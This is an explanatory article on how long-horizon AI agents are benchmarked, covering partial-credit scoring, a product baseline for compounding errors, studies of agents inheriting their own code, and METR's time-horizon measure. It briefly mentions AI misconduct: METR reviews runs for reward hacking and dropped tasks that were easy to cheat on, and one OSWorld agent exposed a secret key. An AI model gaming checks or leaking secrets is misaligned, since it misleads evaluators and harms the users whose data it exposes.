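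The logs are long, so one language model first summarises each run, and a second compares the summary with the checkpoints. To test this method, four people graded 60 runs, with two people grading each run. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.78. Agreement between the models and the human graders was highest, at 0.72, when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them.

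The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of judge. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance for all four judges, probably because the summaries lost or distorted the evidence. The 0.72 may also be slightly too high, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues used the same human grades to choose the best of 12 combinations and to report its accuracy.

In early tests, no agent completed any of the ten puzzles, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every model zero. With checkpoints, the ten models in the main test scored between 5% (Nemotron-3 Nano) and 35% (GPT-5.1 Codex Max). Both are old models, so the scores are only a historical baseline.

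An agent may miss checkpoints taken from a published solution if it finds another route. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose puzzles with a single route and saw no such case in the runs they graded by hand. A published solution can also skip steps that its author found obvious. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps and often failed at the later stages, so much of their credit came from routine early work.

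### Is a nearly finished job worth anything?

Partial credit is most useful for comparing models that rarely finish a task. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full credit in only 1.0–3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Vrdoljak and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly better than the other three. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ranking would have depended on about 5 to 19 successful runs per model.

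Developers also need enough checkpoints to tell which stage of a run went wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticises TheAgentCompany because many of its tasks have fewer than three checkpoints, each worth a lot of points. The paper uses three to five per task, so that a grader can distinguish an agent that never found the right file from one that miscalculated.

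The argument for strict gates is that some work has no value if its central point is wrong. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) makes this case with 223 professional tasks, although they test judgement more than long sequences of dependent work. In one task, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline. A model can produce a competent valuation and still miss that the deadline suggests the buyer thinks the company is underpriced. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. The best of 16 models met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of the tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so a plain average would have given them substantial credit.

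A plain average would also reward a `wxlog` report with the wrong record length, because the report could still earn credit for the file type and clear writing. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the tasks GPT-6-Astra failed also cost more than those it passed, at an estimated average of $664 versus $101, because failed runs usually last longer.

Easy stages can inflate a partial score, and how much they do depends on how the author divides the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) shows this by reporting four scores for web research tasks. Each task has checkpoints made up of smaller steps. Suppose one checkpoint has eight easy steps and another has two hard ones, and an agent gets all the easy steps and one hard step right.

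| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | Not every step is correct | 0 |
| Whole checkpoints completed | 1 / 2 | 0.5 |
| Average fraction of each checkpoint | (8/8 + 1/2) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Fraction of all steps | 9 / 10 | 0.9 |

The last score is the highest because it weights the easy checkpoint four times as heavily as the hard one. An author could raise it further by splitting the easy work into smaller steps, even if the agent did exactly the same work.

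Uneven weights can reduce this problem. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, gives far more weight to leaking personal information than to a cosmetic mistake, so an agent can't make up for a leak with many routine successes. A weighted mean still gives some credit to an agent that does serious harm. OSWorld 2.0 reports safety separately for some tasks. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site but exposed a secret key stored in one of the project's files.

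Gates need correct checks. In a job with five equal stages, a faulty check removes a fifth of a good run's score under a weighted mean, but all of it if the check is a gate. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore test their graders on more than the reference solution. Each grader must give the untouched project zero, and for 35 tasks it must also accept a different solution known to be valid. A blocker is a reasonable compromise when a requirement is essential but the check might be wrong, because it limits the score without reducing it to zero.

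A benchmark should report the share of tasks finished separately from any score that includes partial credit. In the 2025 version of TheAgentCompany, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and had a combined score of 39.3%. The scoring formula implies that it earned about 48% of the available points overall and about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish. These figures can't be worked out from the combined score alone, because an agent could score 40% either by finishing 40% of the tasks and earning nothing on the rest, or by earning 80% of the points on every task and finishing none. Inspect's *The Agent Company*, a version of the benchmark for the UK government's testing software, reports completion and progress separately.

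## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, but a low score doesn't show why. Peng and colleagues separate three causes that benchmark results often mix together. The table applies them to a longer version of the `wxlog` job.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| More chances to fail | The program has ten record types to decode instead of one, each as easy as the first | Measure each stage separately and multiply the success rates |
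| Harder stages | One of the extra record types is encrypted | Compare long and short jobs whose stages are equally difficult |
| Damage from earlier work | A wrong note about the record length misleads the agent later | Compare runs that keep the earlier work with runs that start each stage from a clean or corrected state |

Length here means the length of the task, not the run, because failures make runs longer. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), repeated failures turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

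### How much can ordinary errors explain?

Suppose an agent completes each stage with probability p, its failures are independent, and it can't recover from a failure. Its chance of completing n stages is pⁿ. Success drops below one half at the 7th stage if p is 90%, at the 69th if p is 99%, and at the 693rd if p is 99.9%. Small improvements per stage therefore make much longer tasks possible, and success can fall steeply with length even if the agent has no special weakness on long tasks.

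*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products through a series of feature requests, then checked the finished products with 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. The strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. If plans failed independently, a 98% pass rate would produce a fully working product in only 52% of builds (0.98³²). The observed share is higher, probably because failures cluster in a few builds. Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53%. With 32 independent plans, raising the pass rate per plan from 90% to 98% would be enough to produce that increase.

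The same arithmetic applies to very low scores. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 programming requests, where each request builds on the agent's own earlier code. The best model solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 chains were not solved by any model. An agent with an 84.5% chance of completing each of ten steps would also finish about 18.5% of chains, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the agent got worse as it went along.

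### The product baseline and the horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose to measure how much of the decline ordinary errors do not explain. Their method starts from the rule that, if a task needs every one of n stages, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of completing each stage given that all earlier stages are complete. This is true whether or not the stages affect one another.

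The method then replaces the chances in a full run with rates from separate tests. For each stage, the benchmark's developers prepare a checkpoint in which the earlier stages are already complete, start the same model and harness from there many times, and record the success rate qᵢ. Multiplying these rates gives the **product baseline**:

P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Peng and colleagues' example is a job with four repairs. If the agent completes each one 80% of the time from its checkpoint, the baseline is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An agent that completes the whole job in 41% of its runs has shown no weakness beyond its error rate on single repairs. Suppose it completes only 10%. The **horizon residual** is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

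Γ = ln(P(expected) / P(observed)) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41.

A residual of 1.41 means the agent succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted from the separate tests. Zero means the prediction was right, and a negative residual means the agent succeeded more often than predicted.

Developers can also split the residual by stage. If rᵢ is the success rate on stage i among full runs that completed every earlier stage, the residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ / rᵢ) over the stages. Suppose the third repair succeeds 80% of the time from the checkpoint but only 44% of the time in full runs that reach it. It then contributes ln(0.80 / 0.44) ≈ 0.6 of the 1.41 residual. The cause may still be an earlier mistake, such as a careless edit during the first repair that did no harm until the third.

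The residual doesn't identify a cause, because many faults could produce the same number. The agent's earlier edits may have broken something, a long transcript may have distracted the model, or the agent may have lost track of the goal. The separate tests may also be easier than the full job, because the checkpoints can reveal the next stage and the separate runs may have a larger total budget. Finding the cause requires another experiment that changes one thing, such as clearing the conversation before each repair, and keeps the rest fixed. Peng and colleagues add that each such change needs its own prediction, since clearing the conversation could affect the separate tests too.

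Estimating the residual takes many runs, especially when success is rare. Suppose the developers run each of the four checkpoints 50 times and the whole job 50 times, and get exactly the rates in the example. Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a 95% interval for the residual of about 0.5 to 2.3, so the true shortfall could be anywhere from a factor of 1.7 to 10. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 10% success rate on the whole job, which is based on five successes.

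### When the baseline breaks down

The product baseline assumes that one failed stage ends the attempt, but an agent can sometimes recover. For example, it might misread the record length in `wxlog`, see absurd temperatures, go back to correct the mistake, and still finish the task. The baseline is too low in such cases, so a negative residual may only mean that the agent can fix its own errors.

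Some tasks can be completed by more than one route. For example, an agent might work out a file format by reading the machine code or by studying sample files. Its chance of success depends on which route it takes and whether it can switch, so it can't be calculated by multiplying a single set of stage success rates. For such tasks, Peng and colleagues suggest simulating how the agent moves from one state to another.

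**Incompatible checkpoints.** Developers usually build checkpoints from a reference solution, but an agent may solve the first stage in a different, equally valid way. If it has organised the code differently, the second stage's checkpoint starts it in a situation it would never reach in its own run. Multiplying the stages' success rates then combines results that couldn't come from the same attempt.

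The baseline is hard to test when success rates are near zero. With twenty stages at 50% each, it predicts about one success in a million runs. Failing every run is consistent with that prediction, but an agent with serious additional weaknesses would also fail every run. If the observed rate is exactly zero, its logarithm is undefined.

Averaging stage success rates across jobs before multiplying them also distorts the baseline. Suppose one two-stage job has a success rate of 90% at each stage and another has 50% at each stage. Multiplying the rates within each job gives predictions of 81% and 25%, which average 53%. Averaging across the jobs first gives 70% at each stage, which multiplies to 49%.

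Grading mistakes can also create a residual. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a model judge's verdicts differed from those of hand-written tests in 1.4% of cases, and from those of tests taken from existing software projects in 32.4%. At the higher rate, grading errors could be larger than a small residual. The result also depends on how the author divides the job. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them. They found no published study that follows their whole procedure, but two programming benchmarks include the most important comparison, between agents that start each stage from correct code and agents that continue from their own code.

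### What happens when agents inherit their own code?

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung et al., 2026) arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, in the order the projects' developers fixed them. Nearly all the chains have three bugs, and the bugs in a chain affect overlapping code. In one condition, the agent starts each bug with code that contains the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs. In another, it starts with the code it left after working on the previous bug.

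The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own code. These are averages over seven models and three ways of managing the model's context, and accuracy fell in all 21 combinations. The table shows the results by position for two of the models.

| Model | Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Correct | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
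| GPT-5.5 | Its own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

Ruling out harder stages and more chances to fail leaves the inherited code as the explanation for this fall. The later bugs were easier than the first when the agent started from correct code. The figures are success rates for single bugs, so having more chances to fail wouldn't lower them.

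In the simplest configuration, the models failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of these cases (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Some of these 318 failures may be due to chance variation between runs.

Among such failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file, the agent had changed too little earlier on about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain, the developers' fix for the first bug covered five files. The agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and fixing a later bug required the changes to the other three. A human developer with only that report might have done the same. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that no agent could have inferred some of the hidden requirements. They expect the share to be small but don't measure it. Some of these failures may therefore come from missing information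 rather than poor work.

Inherited code greatly reduced how much of a chain the agents got done, but average success on whole chains fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. Jin and colleagues don't calculate a horizon residual, but these averages give a rough one of ln(20.0 / 17.0), or 0.16. The residual is small because a chain can succeed only if every earlier fix passes its tests, and when they all pass, the agent inherits fairly sound code. Inherited code does most of its damage in chains that have already failed.

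The choice of chains affects both results. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs when it started from correct code. This removes chains that fail because the bugs are too hard, but it also makes 58.9% a poor estimate of success on ordinary bugs. Earlier mistakes probably also do more harm when bugs overlap than they would in the varied work of a typical project.

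*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences. It contains 98 milestones reconstructed from the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. A milestone is a group of changes that serve one development goal, and each project has between 9 and 23 of them. Each milestone becomes available once the agent has finished the milestones it depends on.

Agents scored about 80% or higher when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from correct code. When they worked through all of a project's milestones in sequence on the same code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was largest on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

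Each of these scores is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it isn't a success rate and can't go into a product baseline. Recall is the share of the milestone's new tests that the agent gets to pass, and precision falls when the agent breaks tests that passed before. If either one is low, the score is low. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 existing ones. An agent that passes all 17 but breaks 18 existing tests (0.3%) has a precision of 0.5 and a score of 0.67. The share of milestones completed without any failing test was much lower than the scores, at 13.37% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro.

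Recall grew steadily through the sequences while precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still add features but couldn't stop old ones from breaking. There is good evidence that damage accumulates, but a fall from 80% to 38% doesn't mean that the agents did each new piece of work half as well. If an agent breaks something and never repairs it, that fault can cause test failures in many later milestones.

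An agent can also break work it had already completed. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), where agents search a repository for bugs and fix them, 28 repairs passed partway through a run but failed at the end. Nineteen runs finished with fewer working repairs than they had at their best point.

### Does the same happen in everyday projects?

These results all come from programming. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested less specialised work, with 32 everyday projects collected from people of diverse backgrounds. The projects run in a simulated world with 70 web applications, 194 services that keep their data between actions, and environments for running code.

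Each project has several subtasks that depend on one another. A later subtask may need a decision the agent made earlier, a value it calculated or a file it produced, and a project can take thousands of steps. Grading uses the final state of the applications and the files the agent made. Programs check the state, and graders use rubrics to assess the subtasks. A project has 195 criteria on average.

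The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a widely used agent harness. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project. The better harness added only seven percentage points, so weak software around the model explains only part of the failure.

The absence of any completed project gives limited information about an agent's ability, because even moderate success on subtasks can produce very few completed projects. If each project had only five subtasks and the agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each one, it would complete about 0.8% of projects. A benchmark with 32 projects would most likely record none.

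Chua also ran some of the subtasks on their own, with the same scoring criteria, and found that agents did substantially worse on them as part of a complete project. Harder work therefore can't explain the difference. The likely explanations are wrong values or files from earlier subtasks and the long history that the agent has to manage, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. The result also makes it unlikely that the decline in ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone is specific to software repositories.

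### Is the damage in the files or in the conversation?

Earlier mistakes can stay both in the environment and in the text that the model sees. ChainSWE helps to separate the two with a third condition, in which the agent inherits its own code, as before, but also keeps the conversation from the earlier bugs. Average accuracy was 36.9%, almost the same as the 36.5% with a fresh conversation, so the damage in these chains was mainly in the files.

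Keeping the conversation raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 42.2% to 46.8%, while the other models gained little or nothing. GPT-5.5 may have used its notes on earlier bugs to work around the effects of those bugs. ChainSWE has about three bugs per chain and allows at most 100 turns per bug, so its results can't show what happens over much longer histories.

Errors left in a model's context can make later errors more likely. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinha and colleagues (2025) in which a model tracks a changing state over many turns. The researchers edited the record of the model's previous answers to contain more or fewer errors, then compared its accuracy at the same turn. The model was more accurate when the record contained fewer errors. Because the turn and the format of the history were the same, length alone can't explain the difference. The task is artificial, though,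 and Peng and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how common or large the effect is in real agent work.

Summarising the history can also lower accuracy. In ChainSWE, inheriting code lowered accuracy by 33% in relative terms when the model kept the full text of the history, by 40% when the harness summarised it, and by 41% when separate models viewed and edited files. Jin and colleagues attribute the larger losses to missing or inconsistent information.

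Peng and colleagues cite a larger difference from SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 project-sized programming tasks. None of the 71 runs with summarised histories passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. This is weaker evidence than ChainSWE's smaller difference because nobody assigned SWE-Marathon runs to have their histories summarised. Runs that were already failing may have gone on long enough to need summarising.

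### Does each minute of work carry the same risk?

The product baseline needs a list of stages. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler model that needs only the length of the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the work. Success then falls with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

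S(t) = 0.5^(t / h),

where t is the human working time and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

In the version on Forethought's website, Ord gives one reason to expect this pattern, which is that a task may be a series of steps and failing any one of them could end the attempt. The model is then a continuous form of pⁿ, with minutes in place of stages.

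Ord tested the model against data from METR, a research organisation that had measured success on research-engineering tasks of different lengths, and found a good fit. Ord took this as a hint about why agents fail, but several causes could combine to give the same curve. For example, longer tasks might have harder stages but also more opportunities to recover, and the two effects could roughly cancel.

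Gus Hamilton later reanalysed the data with a slightly more flexible model, a Weibull distribution. It adds one number, κ, which allows the failure rate to change with length:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / h)^κ).

This is Ord's model when κ is 1. If κ is lower, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. The online post *on economics of a s i agents* reports that Hamilton estimated a κ of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading AI models of the time, and says his model may fit as well as Ord's. The table compares the two models for an agent with a half-life of one hour, using a κ of 0.7 as an example.

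| Human working time | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts the criticism and writes that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. They do better than the original model predicts on tasks longer than their half-life, and worse on shorter ones. The difference matters most for very short and very long tasks. The two curves are close between 30 minutes and two hours, but at eight hours the predictions in the table differ by a factor of about 13.

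An agent's failure rate can decline over the course of a task even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose half the tasks of every length suit the agent and half don't, and its failure rate is constant on each kind, with a half-life of three hours on the first and 20 minutes on the second. Overall, it succeeds on 46% of one-hour tasks and 32% of two-hour tasks. So 54% of attempts appear to fail in the first hour and only 30% of the rest in the second, because most of the attempts that get past the first hour are on tasks that suit the agent.

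The decline in Ord's failure rate is also compatible with ChainSWE, where accuracy fell from one bug to the next. Ord's rate describes only attempts that have not yet failed, while ChainSWE keeps grading later bugs after the agent has failed an earlier one. To find out whether agents become more or less reliable during a task, researchers would have to record when each run first went wrong, which success rates for tasks of different lengths don't show.

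## How is task length turned into a measure of capability?

Ord and Hamilton fitted their failure-rate models to data from METR, which measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR uses such data to give each agent a single number, its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that an agent completes half the time. Unlike a score of 43% on Terminal-Bench, a time horizon of two hours sounds meaningful even to someone who doesn't know the tasks, but it is easy to misread.

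### From human times to a curve

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts by timing people on the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three analysts finish the `wxlog` job in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

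Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data in October in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR has no valid timing for 29% of its tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's figure instead.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

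ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster with length. Each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so nine related tasks together count three times as much as one unrelated task, not nine times.

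At a success rate of 50%, the left side of the formula is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the left side is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

If the fit gives an agent an α of 4.144 and a β of 0.6, the agent's 50% horizon is 2^(4.144/0.6), or 120 minutes. That β is roughly the average in the original study, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

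| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. It is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without checking it, but it depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. With Ord's constant failure rate, the same two-hour 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 39 minutes.

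METR (2026) warns in a January note on the limits of the measure that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If the example agent improves only on long tasks, the new fit might have a 50% horizon of three hours and a flatter slope (β = 0.45). The 80% horizon would then fall from 24 to 21 minutes, even though the agent had not become worse at any task.

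METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. For the example agent it would be about 36 seconds, and METR would need many very short tasks to measure it. One broken task could noticeably change the result.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are a person's working time, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty, not the time an agent can work alone. An agent that runs all day without solving anything difficult has a short horizon. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

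An agent with a two-hour time horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in the original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent and the fitted curve were correct. Retrying therefore helps less than you would expect from the 50% figure. Two attempts would solve 75% of tasks if an agent had an even chance on every task, but only about 58% with GPT-5's mixture and an even chance on the middle third.

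The variation between tasks also makes "80% success" ambiguous. If an agent succeeds on three one-hour tasks 99%, 80% and 10% of the time, its success rate is 80% on the task of median difficulty but averages 63% across all three. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates these two meanings and argues that METR's 80% horizons are about an order of magnitude off. Someone giving an agent a random one-hour task needs the average. METR's figure is closer to the average than to the median-task rate because METR fits the curve to all the runs together, but the curve's simple shape may still make the figure inaccurate.

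The people whom METR times are also new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says its figures probably overstate how long an expert who knows the project would need. The tasks mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Finally, a task must be a single piece of work that people can't easily split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, Peng and colleagues' hundred independent renames would be a short task, while debugging a system where each fix reveals another fault could be a long one.

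### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because some were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. The table compares the two versions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
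| Tasks of eight hours or longer | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimated times for the other 26.

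The new version also changed the trend, because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also moved to new testing software, Inspect, but attributes only a small part of the change to that. A time horizon, though measured in hours, therefore depends on which tasks the developers chose, just as a percentage score does.

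In a February progress report, METR (2026) said even the new set was already nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could do most of its tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Under the formula, with a β of 0.6, an agent with a true horizon of 32 hours would complete 65% of 16-hour tasks and 77% of eight-hour tasks. Every task in the set would be shorter than the agent's horizon, so estimating the 50% point would require extrapolation, with only a few very long tasks to guide it.

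Saturation also makes small analysis choices matter more. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reports a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. The figures in the table predate this correction. In October, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* listed Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, based on METR's data file, compared with 5.3 hours in January.

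### Tasks as long as a working week

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results on METR's new task suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2's tasks would take people far longer than those in the earlier sets. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, credits the news site The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

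The figures fit the earlier measurements. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would reach about 49 hours a year later, slightly more than a working week.

It is harder to tell from the reported doubling times alone whether progress has sped up or slowed down, because they depend on the tasks and the starting date. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, but the original study found about seven months for models released between 2019 and 2025. Four months is close to Time Horizon 1.1's figure of 131 days for models since 2023. Time Horizon 1.1 also gave 89 days for models since 2024, which is shorter than the new figure of about 110 days.

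Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and some would probably fail. The new suite extends the measurement to tasks that would challenge current agents, but it therefore has less direct evidence of how long those tasks take people.

### Work that needs judgment

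The November update also includes tasks whose answers a program can't judge. In one, the agent designs a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR staff score the design. In another, models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments and that METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

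Faisal also reports that METR could use none of the designs, but that Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model was "clearly below the bar", which suggests that models have improved at designing evaluations. A design might pass the bar without being good enough to use, but Faisal doesn't explain the grading scale.

There is no obvious way to add these results to a time horizon chart. A person might spend a week designing an evaluation and still produce a bad one, so the time spent is a poor measure of how hard the task is to do well. There are also too few judgment tasks to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

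The choice of tasks matters because training works better for some tasks than others. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A horizon based on automatically checked tasks therefore covers work where models can be expected to improve fastest.

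### How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, even if it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. To test how much this matters, ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty in the human times when calculating the horizons and doubling times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The table applies the results to a model with a horizon of 4.9 hours.

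| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons | A 4.9-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% | 4.9 hours, with a wider interval |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% | 6.3–7.2 hours |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 | 2.1 or 11.3 hours |

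METR averages only the successful attempts, which can understate how long a task takes. If the fourth analyst on the `wxlog` job would have needed eight hours but gave up after six, the recorded time of two hours is too short for a typical analyst. The agent's horizon is then also too short because it uses the same scale.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that changes all human times by the same factor also changes every horizon by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same. For example, if horizons of one, two and four hours should be 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, each is still twice the previous one. The criticism therefore weakens claims that a model has a horizon of five hours rather than ten, but has little effect on claims about how fast horizons have grown.

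The trend would change if the error depended on task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible cause, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but this can't be tested with the public data. Suppose recorded horizons rise from 4 to 40 hours in a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the people who did the 40-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the 4-hour tasks, the slower group would need 80 hours for the longer tasks, and the true doubling time would be 2.8 months.

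Estimates could have the opposite effect. If experts guess 40 hours for tasks that take 20, the true doubling time in the same example is 5.2 months. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, so even a few carefully timed long tasks would be a valuable check.

### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve that the data can bend, and required only that difficulty never falls as human time rises:

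ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t)).

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for an AI. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below the average for its length, and accounts for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs. The per-task difficulty comes from item-response theory, a method used in school testing to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers.

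Difficulty barely rises as the time a human needs for a task increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside this range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to METR's straight line. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI with a 15-minute horizon does only slightly better on tasks of any length than one with a 4-minute horizon.

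To check whether the extra flexibility was justified, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each version to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both new versions predicted more accurately than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs of the GPT-4 era with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those AIs' estimates moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs in the data, all three versions gave nearly the same curve.

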